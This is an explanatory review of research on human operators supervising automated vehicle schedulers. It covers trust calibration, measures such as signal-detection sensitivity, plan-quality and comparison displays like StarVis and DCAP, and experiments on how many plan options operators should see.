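# Plan-quality and performance-prediction displays and operator trust in automated vehicle schedulers

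## What does the operator of an automated vehicle scheduler decide?

An automated scheduler, or planner, is software that produces a plan, or schedule, which is a complete assignment of tasks to a team of vehicles with the order and timing of those tasks. A human operator then accepts, changes or rejects the plan. Uncrewed vehicles often need more staff than comparable vehicles with a crew on board, and since the mid-2000s the US Defense Department has wanted to reverse that ratio so that one person supervises several vehicles. Clare (2013) describes this history in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, along with a simulated mission that shows what the operator's job involves.

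Clare's 20-minute mission runs in OPS-USERS, a simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The operator has four vehicles: a fixed-wing search aircraft, a rotary-wing one, a boat and an armed aircraft. Ten targets are hidden on the map. When a vehicle finds one, the operator identifies it as hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a priority. The vehicles then follow the hostile targets until the operator approves a missile launch. Meanwhile, the rest of the map still needs searching, and vehicles keep returning to base to refuel. There are usually more tasks than the team can do, and every five minutes a chat message changes what matters most.

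Nobody could plan this well by hand in the time available. Ten tasks can be divided among four vehicles in about a million ways, or just over a billion once the order of each vehicle's tasks counts too. Software can search those possibilities far faster than a person can, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method guarantees the best plan without the computing time growing extremely fast as tasks are added. The planner in Clare's mission has only seconds, so it produces a good plan quickly rather than searching for the best one. Even the best plan may stop being the best a minute later, when a target moves.

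### Why a person stays in the loop

The main argument for giving the operator a real role, even though the software is much faster, is that the software is brittle. A planner works only with the variables, goals and limits that its designers thought important and could quantify. If the weather turns, a vehicle fails or a commander changes the aim of the mission, and nobody coded for that event, the planner goes on optimising for a situation that no longer exists. Designers also build in assumptions that are easy to forget, such as how far ahead the planner should look. Clare quotes a warning in the Defense Department's 2011 roadmap for uncrewed systems that algorithms excellent at the problem they were written for "may fail, and fail badly" on a different one.

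The chat messages in the MIT mission are a small example of this. An operator who reads that hostile targets now matter more than searching understands at once, but the planner has no access to the message. It keeps producing plans for the old priorities until the operator changes the objective function, the formula it uses to score plans.

Some decisions are also left to the operator for legal and moral reasons. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, point out that a human expert can be held legally responsible for a decision and an algorithm cannot, and that rules such as the European AI Act call for human oversight where the stakes are high. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it bears more on civil uses such as search and rescue. In the MIT mission, only the operator can identify a target or approve a launch.

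Neither argument shows that the operator will do any good. Brittle automation leaves a person something to add, and several studies have found that people and algorithms together can beat either alone under certain conditions. But an operator who approves every plan without reading it contributes no judgement. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes this difficulty as an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice trouble and step in effectively.

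### The choices on the screen

When the planner in the MIT mission computes a plan that scores at least five per cent better than the current one, a button turns green and flashes, and a sound plays. The operator can then do any of the following:

- Open the proposed plan and accept it. The vehicles receive a new list of priorities and sort out the assignments among themselves.
- Open it, cancel, and keep the current plan.
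- Try a what-if assignment, by dragging a task that the planner left out into the plan. The planner computes a new plan around that task if it can, and the operator sees the effect before committing to it.
- Change the objective function, so that the planner gives some kinds of task more weight than others.
- Add a search task, which draws the vehicles towards a part of the map they have neglected.
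- Ask for a new plan at any time, whether or not the button is flashing.
- Leave the button alone, in which case the current plan carries on.

Researchers count four of the operator's actions as interventions, meaning that they steer the planner: asking for a new plan, adding a task, changing the objective function and trying a what-if assignment.

Operators do use the less obvious options, such as trying a what-if assignment or adjusting the objective function. Clare went back over the records of a 2012 experiment in which 30 people each ran two missions. They tried a what-if assignment on about 17 per cent of the planner's proposed plans in the opening minutes, and on about a third after five minutes. The chance that they would adjust the objective function was roughly even for most of the mission, but fell to about a quarter between the fifth and tenth minutes. The share of time they spent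 on tasks dropped from around 60 per cent to around 30 per cent as the mission went on.

Doing nothing is the hardest of these choices to interpret. An operator who ignores the flashing button may have judged the current plan good enough, be busy identifying a target, or have stopped paying attention. Sometimes waiting is the right choice. Clare cites work by Walker and colleagues on robot swarms, which are groups of machines that coordinate without a central controller. After one command, a swarm can need time to settle before the next one helps.

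### Trust and reliance

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, here the planner, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting a proposed plan.

Trust and reliance do not always match, and Lee and See explain how with a chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose an operator has watched the planner produce three sensible plans in a row. She believes it is competent, trusts it, and intends to accept the fourth plan. Then a target appears that she has to identify, and she leaves the fourth plan unopened for two minutes. Her trust has not changed, but a log of her clicks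 would show a plan she did not accept. An operator can also accept a plan he distrusts because he has no time to make a better one. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the automation all affect how closely reliance follows trust. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, add the risk attached to the decision and the person's skill at doing the task unaided.

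The goal is therefore calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, rather than more trust. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the planner's ability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. Both have done damage outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their benefits.

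Lee and See distinguish calibration from two finer properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's ability changes. An operator whose trust hardly shifts as the planner goes from excellent to poor has trust with low resolution. Specificity is whether trust is matched to the right part of the system and the right moment. If a planner were very good at dividing search areas but poor at deciding which target can wait, an operator whose trust had high specificity would check the second kind of decision more carefully. Specificity matters most when the operator has to act on a particular plan, because knowing that the planner is right 80 per cent of the time does not tell the operator whether this plan is one of the other 20 per cent. In what follows, *calibrated trust* means trust that matches how good the planner is in the situation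 at hand.

Much of the older research studied automation that the operator could switch off. Operators compared their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves, and took over when their self-confidence was greater. In the MIT mission, the operator cannot switch the automation off, steer individual vehicles or assign them tasks directly, and the planner cannot change the overall plan without the operator's approval. Clare gives workload as the reason, since an operator who tried to run several vehicles by hand alongside a steady flow of other duties would soon be overloaded.

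So the operator's trust has to show in when and how they intervene. An operator with too little trust may keep requesting and adjusting new plans until there is no time left for anything else, while one with too much accepts the scheduler's plans without looking for evidence against them. Counting interventions cannot distinguish these operators from competent ones, because an operator may intervene often out of suspicion or because they have correctly seen that the planner is neglecting half the map.

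For that reason some experimenters record trust and interventions separately. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated ring of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisors had one control, a slider that widened the ring for a faster search or narrowed it for surer detection. They filled in a 14-question trust scale before each session and, during the session, reported whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused until they made one. Supervisors differed a good deal in how their trust responded to the robots' recent success. Williams and colleagues placed about a third of them in a group that lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and about 8 per cent in a group that lost it slowly and regained it quickly.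 The method records changes in trust in detail but does not show whether the trust was deserved.

### Measuring calibration

A questionnaire has the same limit. Tatasciore and colleagues asked people to rate six statements about the planner from 1 to 5, but an average of 4 is desirable only if the planner deserves that much trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately.

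The obvious alternative is to observe behaviour and measure the agreement rate, which is how often the operator accepts the planner's proposals. This measure can mislead badly. In an invented example, a planner proposes one plan in each of eight missions, and five of the plans are good. Operator X accepts the five good plans and refuses the three bad ones, so all eight decisions are right. Operator Y has the same agreement rate but accepts three good plans and two bad ones, and refuses two good plans and one bad one, so only four of Y's eight decisions are right.

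| | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Good plans accepted | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Bad plans refused | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Right decisions | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.25 | −0.18 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.16 | −0.34 |

Y would have done better by accepting all eight plans without reading them, which would have given five right decisions. The agreement rate alone does not show this, because it is 62.5 per cent for both operators. That equals the planner's own success rate, so both operators look perfectly matched to it.

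The two operators differ in the second and third rows of the table. A correct acceptance is taking the planner's advice when it is right, and a correct rejection is refusing it when it is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues call accepting incorrect advice *misuse* and rejecting correct advice *disuse*. Some experimenters define correct acceptance more strictly. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the person also had to identify whether the information behind the advice was accurate, which rules out lucky guesses.

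The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions on uncertain evidence. It splits performance into how well a person can tell two situations apart and how readily he or she leans towards one answer. Let *H* be the share of good plans the operator accepts and *F* the share of bad plans the operator accepts. Then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

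where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero for someone who accepts good and bad plans equally often, and it rises as the two rates separate. Bias, *c*, is negative for someone who leans towards agreeing. Since z has no finite value at 0 or 1, experimenters replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of plans of that kind. X's rates therefore become 0.9 and 0.17, and X's slight lean towards agreeing is purely a product of that correction. Y's sensitivity is close to zero. Y cannot tell the planner's good plans from its bad ones.

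Keeping bias and sensitivity separate matters because a display can change one without changing the other. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, gave 73 students a series of missions in which a planner, right 80 per cent of the time, recommended one of two vehicles. When the screen showed more of the planner's reasoning, the students accepted 92 per cent of its good advice, compared with 88 per cent when it showed less. Their bias towards agreeing also grew, from −0.30 to −0.48, but there was no detectable change in sensitivity, their ability to tell good advice from bad.

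Even correct acceptances can overstate how much the planner helped, because an operator may accept a good plan that he or she would have chosen anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision already matches the advice. The usual solution is to have people decide alone, show them the advice, and let them decide again. Berger and colleagues applied a version of this analysis to ten datasets from medicine, news, online reviews and other fields. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Putting these rates into the formula as rough averages gives a sensitivity of only about 0.4. None of those people were supervising vehicles, and the method suits vehicle scheduling badly because an operator can hardly draft a full plan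 before looking at the planner's.

Correct rejections raise a more practical problem because operators have few chances to make them. If a planner is right 80 per cent of the time, an operator sees about ten bad plans in 50 missions, so one lapse lowers that person's correct-rejection rate by about ten percentage points. A study can therefore measure how often operators accept good plans much more precisely than how often they refuse bad ones, even though refusing bad plans is the reason for having an operator.

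All these measures also require knowing which decision was correct. Tatasciore and colleagues could mark each decision because they had designed the missions so that one of the two vehicles was the better choice. In a 20-minute mission where targets move and each plan replaces the last, nobody can say for certain which of the planner's proposals the operator should have refused. The MIT experiments relied mainly on area coverage, the share of the search area that the vehicles had searched, and on how often the operator intervened.

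## What do plan-quality displays show, and where do the numbers come from?

During a mission, the operator has to judge plans from what is on her screen, because nobody can tell her which ones deserve acceptance. A plan-quality display shows a plan's score, its predicted outcome, the planner's confidence in it, or how it compares with another plan. OPS-USERS, the MIT simulation, has two such displays, a graph of plan scores on the main screen and a tool for comparing plans side by side.

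### The graph and the comparison tool

The main screen shows a map of the vehicles, targets and search tasks, a timeline of coming events, the chat window and the performance plot. Clare explains that the plot's blue line shows the current plan's score and its red line shows the score that the planner predicts for its proposal. A button flashes when the red line is above the blue one by a gap of five per cent.

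Pressing the button opens the Schedule Comparison Tool, which shows three plans as coloured shapes. The grey shape on the left is the plan the vehicles are following now, and the green one on the right is the planner's proposal. The blue shape in the middle is the working plan, which starts identical to the proposal and changes when the operator tries something. Each shape has a grid showing how much of the map the vehicles would search, and a ladder showing what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan includes.

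When the operator tries a what-if assignment, the blue shape changes to match the new working plan. If the medium rung of the ladder drops, for example, she can see that adding the task would mean giving up a medium-priority one. Designers call this kind of shape a configural display, which combines several quantities in one figure so that people can spot differences between plans by eye.

The operator therefore sees a plan's score in one place and its contents in another. The performance plot shows that the proposal is better by the planner's formula, but not why. The comparison tool shows which tasks and areas would change, and she has to decide whether the change is an improvement.

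### What goes into the score

In the original testbed, the objective function counted the tasks in a plan, weighted by priority, and favoured plans that lost little time when tasks switched between vehicles. The operator could not change it. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, replaced it with a function that operators could adjust during the mission. It had five ingredients:

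- **Area coverage.** The vehicles search as much new ground as possible. They ignore the operator's own search tasks and stop following known targets.
- **Search and loiter tasks.** This is the share of the operator's own tasks that the plan includes. A loiter task keeps the armed aircraft circling at a chosen spot.
- **Target tracking.** This is the share of known targets that the vehicles would follow.
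- **Hostile destruction.** This is the share of eligible hostile targets that the armed aircraft would attack.
- **Fuel efficiency.** The vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often.

The operator could only switch each ingredient on or off. Ingredients had a weight of 1.0 when on and 0.05 when off, except for hostile destruction, which had a weight of zero when off so that the planner could not plan an attack without permission. Clare and colleagues avoided a sliding scale because people who adjust a number from a starting value tend not to move it far enough.

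Adjustable weights make scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of its weighted ratings, 0.8 for area coverage and 0.5 for target tracking. The plan scores 1.3. If the operator switches area coverage off, the same plan scores 0.5, although no vehicle has changed course. A score can rank two plans under the same settings, but a lower score after the settings change does not mean that the mission is going worse.

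### A better score and an unsearched quarter

An invented example shows how a higher score can hide a loss. The vehicles have time for seven of eight tasks. The objective function gives five points for a high-priority task, three for a medium one and one for a low one.

| Priority | Points per task | Current plan | Proposed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 tasks, 20 points | 4 tasks, 20 points |
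| Medium | 3 | 2 tasks, 6 points | 3 tasks, 9 points |
| Low | 1 | 1 task, 1 point | No tasks, 0 points |
| Plan score | | 27 | 29 |

The button flashes because the proposed plan scores 7.4 per cent higher than the current one. But the proposal drops a low-priority task that was the only search of an unvisited quarter of the map. Hostile targets could be hiding there, yet the formula ignores that possibility and gives the search one point, like any other low-priority task.

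If the operator had given the search medium priority when she created it, both plans would have scored 29 and the button would not have lit up. The alert therefore depends on a priority that she may have chosen in a hurry ten minutes earlier.

The comparison tool shows the problem to an operator who looks for it. The medium rung of the ladder rises from 67 to 100 per cent, the low rung falls from 100 per cent to zero, and the search grid loses a quarter of the map. She can then drag the search back into the plan and see that doing so removes one medium-priority task. An operator who relies on the graph alone sees only that the red line is above the blue one.

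Whether an added task reaches the five per cent threshold also depends on the current plan's score. Adding one low-priority task to a plan that scores 27 raises the score by 3.7 per cent, too little to set off the alert. The same task added to a plan that scores 15 would set it off. In a busy mission where the current plan scores more than 60, even an extra medium-priority task would not set it off. The planner may therefore have found an improvement just below the threshold even when the button shows no alert.

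Cummings, How and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that this planner is weak at searching remote areas. The software divides the map into cells and estimates the probability, *p*, that each cell hides a target. When a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of a cell, the estimate falls to *p* × (1 − *f*), so a cell with a 20 per cent chance drops to 10 per cent once a vehicle has seen half of it. A vehicle with time to spare takes the path most likely to reveal something new. But computing time grows exponentially with the length of the path, so each vehicle plans only four waypoints ahead and does not head for promising areas beyond that distance. To compensate, the designers let operators add search tasks.

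### How the vehicles bid for tasks

In the example above, the planner used the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm and found a plan with a higher score, so it made no error by its own standard. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced this algorithm, an auction in which the vehicles settle the assignments among themselves, without an auctioneer.

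The auction alternates between two steps. First, each vehicle picks the set of tasks that would give its plan the highest score, and bids on each task the amount it would add to that score. A search on the way to another task adds little travel time, so the vehicle can bid more for it than for the same search on the far side of the map. Then the vehicles exchange bids with their neighbours. The highest bidder keeps each disputed task, and the losers return to the first step. The auction ends when no two vehicles claim the same task.

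The vehicles need to share only their bids, not their positions or routes. This makes the method fast enough that, in the MIT setup, it could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second. The vehicles bid after the operator has accepted a plan, so the red line on the performance plot is based on the planner's prediction of how that bidding will turn out.

Choi and colleagues prove that the auction always reaches an assignment without conflicts, provided that the scoring rule meets certain conditions and the vehicles can pass messages to one another. They also prove that if the vehicles have accurate information, the assignment's score is at least half of the best possible score.

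An invented example shows how an auction can lose that much. An aircraft and a boat each have time for one task. The aircraft would earn 10 points for target A and 9 for target B. The boat would earn 9 for target A and cannot reach target B. The aircraft bids 10 for target A and wins it, which leaves the boat with nothing to do, so the team scores 10. If the aircraft had taken target B and the boat target A, the team would have scored 18.

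The loss cannot be much worse than this, because the best plan can score at most twice as much as the auction's plan. When a vehicle wins a task, it can displace at most two assignments from the best plan: that vehicle's assignment to another task, and another vehicle's assignment to this task. Neither can be worth more than the winning bid, or the auction would have chosen it first.

Half is a worst case, and in simulations the algorithm performed better than earlier auction methods. But the guarantee is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. When the red line rises above the blue one, the planner has found a plan that scores higher than the current one, but a much better plan may still exist. The guarantee also applies only to the score. In the example with the unsearched quarter, even a perfect planner could have dropped the search, because the formula gave it so little value.

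The proof also requires diminishing returns, meaning a task never becomes more valuable because the team has taken on another. Real missions break this condition. For example, an attack on a moving target may be worth nothing unless a second vehicle is tracking the target. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues extended the algorithm to tasks whose value depends on whether the team has assigned another task, or on the relative timing of the two.

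### Four kinds of number

Designers often use terms such as "predicted performance" for different kinds of numbers. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, put projected outcomes, uncertainty, likelihood of error and history of performance in one level of their transparency model. Separating these helps because each can mislead an operator differently.

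| Kind of number | Invented example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score | This plan scores 29. | The formula leaves out something that matters. |
| Forecast | The boat will reach the target in six minutes. | The boat takes ten. |
| Confidence | The boat has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time. | Boats with that rating arrive on time only half the time. |
| Record | Boats arrived on time in 18 of the last 20 missions. | The sea is rougher today. |

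A single mission can prove a forecast wrong, but it can't disprove an 80 per cent confidence that the boat will arrive on time, because the boat should still be late one time in five. Checking a confidence level requires many forecasts, more than an operator sees in a 20-minute mission. A score is even harder to test, because the mission's outcome doesn't show whether the planner applied its formula correctly.

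Both lines on the MIT performance plot are scores. The blue line shows the value of what the vehicles plan to do, but it moves as the mission goes on, so an operator could easily mistake it for a record of how well the team has done. The red line has the word "predicted" in its label, but it does not forecast how many targets the team will find.

Cummings and colleagues note that the planner allows for uncertainty about target locations, but that there is "no uncertainty in the planning itself". It does not account for the chance that a vehicle might break down or fail at a task. Accounting for these failures can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose every task in the 27-point plan is certain to succeed, while each task in the 29-point plan has a 90% chance. The second plan would average 26.1 points, fewer than the first, but the red line would still be on top.

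Cha and colleagues describe a battery display that forecasts how far a drone can fly. It draws a yellow line across the drone's route at the point where the drone could still reach its next waypoint but no longer get home, and a red line where the battery would run out. The operator can compare those lines with what happens and learn how much to rely on them.

### What other displays make visible

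StarVis, an early MIT design, forecasts scheduling problems for an operator supervising four armed drones in a simulation (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006, *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*). Each drone has a scheduled window for every target, during which the operator arms the weapon, fires it and checks the damage. If two drones' windows overlap, the operator may not be able to handle both.

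Each drone has its own StarVis, which is a plain grey rectangle when the drone's schedule has no problems in the next 15 minutes. Triangles appear on the left side for targets that the drone will reach too late, and on the right side for windows that clash with another drone's. Triangles at the top stand for high-priority targets, those at the sides for medium-priority ones and those at the bottom for low-priority ones. A taller triangle means more targets. An operator can see from the outline that a drone has, say, two low-priority clashes and one late arrival.

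She can fix a problem by asking to move a window later, and before she asks, StarVis shows which problems the move would leave or create. Approval is not guaranteed, so a bar above the button shows the chance of it as low for targets in the next five minutes, medium for those five to ten minutes away, and high for later ones. Brzezinski and Cummings added the bar because people using an earlier display had spent too much time asking for delays. They also tested a version of StarVis that showed a change's effect on a single drone against one that showed its effect on all four, and people performed better with the single-drone version.

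Other designers wanted to show trade-offs between plans. A comparison plot from US Air Force researchers has a vertical axis for each property, such as time, fuel and the risk of detection. Each plan is a line that crosses all the axes. If plan A is faster than plan B but easier to detect, their lines cross between those two axes. The plot doesn't combine the properties into a total score, so the operator has to decide how much speed is worth how much risk. However, the scales can make trivial differences look large. If the plans use between 12 and 13 gallons of fuel and the axis covers only that range, that one-gallon difference fills the whole height of the plot.

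Properties with different units cause problems in simpler charts too. *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) compared a bar chart with a pie chart for showing how far a plan had strayed from what the operator intended. The 12 participants found the state and priority of each property faster with the bar chart, and preferred it.

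IMPACT, a US military project on defending a coastal base with air, ground and sea vehicles, combined trade-offs with forecasts and uncertainty. Cha and colleagues describe a version built for experiments, in which the planner recommends plan A and offers plan B as an alternative. A panel called Projected Plan Success has four vertical scales, for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each plan has a circle on every scale that moves up as the plan becomes more acceptable on that property. The properties the planner weights most heavily have wider scales, placed further left, so the operator can also see the weighting.

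A hollow circle marks an uncertain value from the planner, and yellow text beside the panel gives the reason, such as unknown conditions on a road. This shows confidence only coarsely, since the operator learns that something is uncertain and why, but not how likely it is to go wrong. The height of a circle is partly a score, because it depends on both a forecast, such as an arrival time, and someone's earlier decision about how acceptable each arrival time is. The experiments with IMPACT tested which of these kinds of information help operators, and found benefits from showing uncertainty.

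The designers of DCAP, a planner for aircraft carrier decks, put most of their effort into showing who gains and who loses from a new plan. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a display that gives every aircraft a timeline for the next hour, with a colour for each kind of task. The four catapults and the landing strip also have timelines. Some of the catapults share deck space with the landing strip, so the display greys out whichever the crew cannot use at that moment. If an aircraft has a fuel leak, a red vertical line marks the time by which the operator must have a new plan.

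The operator first ranks four groups by importance: aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew, and support vehicles. Ryan and colleagues chose a ranking because people judge relative importance better than absolute amounts. The planner turns the ranking into weights in its objective function. When it proposes a schedule, each aircraft's timeline splits in two, with the current schedule above and the proposed one below.

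A diamond-shaped display then compares the proposal with the current schedule for each group. A small green triangle means the group does better under the proposal, and a large red one means it does worse. If a large gain for aircraft in the air outweighed a loss for the deck crew, a single score could rise, but the diamond would show both changes. The display still depends on the planner's model of the deck. In early simulations, DCAP did better than manual planning in one scenario and worse in another.

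The newest of these designs, from the German Aerospace Center, is for fighter pilots who will manage a group of drones from the cockpit. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, published online February 2026) compares choosing a mission plan to choosing a route in Google Maps, which usually offers three routes with their duration, distance and fuel efficiency. A mission plan has too many properties to list so briefly, and a pilot has little time to read a longer list.

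They chose the properties with military pilots, using a method called an abstraction hierarchy. It starts from the purpose of a system and works down to its physical parts. The result has five levels:

1. The expected success rate of the whole mission.
2. How well the plan meets the mission's objectives, and how much risk it carries.
3. The parts of those two measures. Tasking, timing and efficient use of resources belong to the objectives. Danger to the pilot's own aircraft, to the drones and to friendly forces belongs to the risk, along with the chance of a mishap.
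4. Physical functions, such as flight and weapon performance.
5. Physical components, such as the engine and hydraulics.

The top three levels are always on the screen, and the pilot can open the other two when there is time. Icons for the third level are light grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. In one example, a missile site appears near an airfield that eight drones are about to attack. The current plan's success rate falls, and the icons for tasking and danger to the drones turn red. The planner shows two alternatives next to the current plan, and the pilot can compare their routes on the map and their timing below it.

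It is unclear whether the success rate in Ernst and colleagues' display is a forecast or a score. Their example plan meets 60 per cent of the objectives, has a risk of 80 per cent, and has a success rate of 40 per cent. They describe the success rate as the sum of the other two measures, but 60 and 80 do not add up to 40. They give no formula, but the rule may be to average the percentage of objectives met with 100 minus the risk, since the average of 60 and 20 is 40. Under that rule, a plan that kept every drone on the ground, achieving nothing at no risk, would have a success rate of 50 per cent. The success rate would then be a score, despite its name, and would mislead a pilot who read it as the chance of success.

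Earlier simulation studies tested the same style of display with airline and drone pilots, who identified abnormal states accurately. The pilots in those studies were judging the condition of a system rather than choosing between plans. Ernst and colleagues said their next step was an evaluation with fighter pilots.

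## Do operators choose better when they can compare plans?

Comparing plans can help operators, but showing too much of the comparison can remove the benefit. The clearest case is StarVis, an MIT display of scheduling problems for four armed drones. In *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, Cummings and Brzezinski (2010) tested two versions of StarVis that look identical until the operator asks what a change would do. People using one version scored well above a group without StarVis, while people using the other scored no better than that group.

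### Two versions of StarVis

The designers built StarVis because an earlier aid had backfired. When two drones' attacks clash, the operator can ask a commander to delay one, but she should ask sparingly. She learns how long the delay will be only if the commander agrees, and the delayed attack may then clash with another.

Brzezinski and Cummings describe an experiment that compared four ways of showing the schedule. One was a table of events, another was a colour-coded timeline, and the third was a timeline that also highlighted clashes and recommended which attack to delay. With the fourth, the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator stopped them. The researchers expected the recommendations to help most, but in busy missions the people who received them performed worst.

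These people asked for more than twice as many delays, on average, as people without automated help. They kept trying to improve the later part of the schedule and neglected the attacks that were due immediately. The screen showed each conflict and a way to fix it, but not how the fix would affect the rest of the schedule, so they could not tell when to stop making changes.

StarVis was meant to fill that gap. Cummings and Brzezinski recruited 15 students and young professionals and gave each one of three displays: the timeline alone, the timeline with a StarVis that showed a delay's effect on a single drone, or the timeline with a StarVis that showed its effect on all four. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person ran two 30-minute missions, one with seven unexpected changes and one with 13. They earned points for destroying the right targets, with more for important and difficult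 ones. They lost points for errors such as attacking friendly forces, and for requesting too many delays.

The operator ticks a box next to the target to see what a delay would do. In the single-drone version, yellow triangles appear only on the star of the drone that would make that attack. She can tick one target for each drone and so see two remedies side by side. In the four-drone version, the triangles can appear on all four stars, and ticking a second target adds its effects to those of the first.

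Suppose drones 2 and 3 both have attacks due in nine minutes. In the single-drone version, the operator ticks both targets and sees that a delay would make drone 2 late for a high-priority target but would cause drone 3 no trouble, so she asks to delay drone 3. If she ticks both targets in the four-drone version, it shows her the effect of delaying both attacks, which she does not want to do. To compare delaying drone 2 with delaying drone 3, she has to tick one target, memorise four stars, untick it and tick the other.

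Participants with the single-drone version scored higher than both other groups, by statistically significant margins. They also had better situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen). Their awareness held up in the busier mission, while the other two groups' dropped sharply. They reported less workload than the four-drone group, although that difference was only marginally significant.

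Cummings and Brzezinski concluded that the four-drone version gave people more information than they could take in under time pressure. Only its users repeatedly ticked and unticked the same target to see what had changed, and they lost time doing so. The best performers, most of whom had the single-drone version, dealt with late arrivals before clashes. This was the right order because a late drone is certain to miss its target, while a clash only means that the operator will be busy.

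The MIT group tested BarVis, a plain bar chart of late arrivals that left out the clashes, and found that people did better with the single-drone StarVis.

The result is striking because the four-drone version gave a more accurate picture. A delay can affect the other drones, and the single-drone version didn't show that. But besides covering fewer drones, the single-drone version was the only one that let people compare two remedies side by side, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Cummings and Brzezinski recommend that displays for urgent decisions cover less. The same data would also fit a recommendation that displays let people compare alternatives directly, however much they cover.

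Each result also comes from only about five people per display. The researchers measured situation awareness partly by counting missed targets, which also lowered the score, so the awareness results are not independent of the scores. The penalty for asking for delays is less of a worry. People who asked for more delays scored lower, but the single-drone version kept its advantage when the researchers accounted for the number of requests.

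### One option, four or eight

StarVis shows the effects of small changes to an existing schedule. Two US Air Force experiments instead gave people ready-made options and varied how many they saw. Each option assigned one vehicle to one task, so it was much simpler than a plan for a whole team.

In the first experiment, by Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019), people worked through a series of tasks and tried to score as many points as possible before time ran out. Eight vehicles were available for each task, and they differed in the points they would earn, the time they would take, the fuel they would use and their chance of detection by the enemy. The screen showed one of the following:

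- the vehicle that would earn the most points
- the four vehicles that would earn the most points
- four vehicles that were each the best on one property
- all eight vehicles.

People did significantly worse when the screen showed only one vehicle. None of the other three displays was clearly better than the others. The task may have been too easy to show differences between them, since people had unlimited time and could look up the details of all eight vehicles with any display. The designers had also balanced the vehicles so that none was plainly the best choice.

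A follow-up experiment added time pressure and a planner that recommended a vehicle. The 12 participants, volunteers who worked at an Air Force base, had 30 seconds for each choice and lost 25 minutes of simulated mission time if they took longer. A plot showed the planner's top option, its top four or all eight, and a line of text below it always named the recommended vehicle. As before, people could point at the plot to see the figures for all eight.

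Each participant worked with two planners. One took all four properties into account, while the other ignored the chance of detection, and participants knew this. The omission was serious, because a vehicle that the enemy detected earned no points. Here is an invented pair of options for a mission of 480 simulated minutes:

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Points if undetected | 50 | 30 |
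| Time per task | 40 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 10% |
| Points per minute, ignoring detection | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average points per task | 25 | 27 |
| Tasks in 480 minutes | 12 | 20 |
| Average total | 300 | 540 |

A planner that ignored detection would rate the two vehicles equally on points per minute. But always choosing a vehicle like B would earn 80 per cent more points than always choosing one like A.

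With the planner that ignored detection, participants scored lower when they saw one option than when they saw four. They chose fastest with four options and slowest with one. With eight, they took about three seconds longer than with four, a difference the researchers doubted would matter in practice.

That last result makes sense because a single "best" option, though quick to read, saves time only if people are willing to accept it unchecked. A vehicle that earns 40 points in 30 minutes is a good choice if the others earn 20 and a poor one if they earn 60, but a plot with one vehicle on it doesn't show what the others earn. Participants who wanted to check the recommendation had to look up the other vehicles' figures. They could call up one property for all eight vehicles or all four properties for one vehicle, but either way they had to remember some figures while they looked up others.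 With the more complete planner, they looked up figures more often when shown one option than when shown four or eight. Across both planners, they also rated their workload higher with one option.

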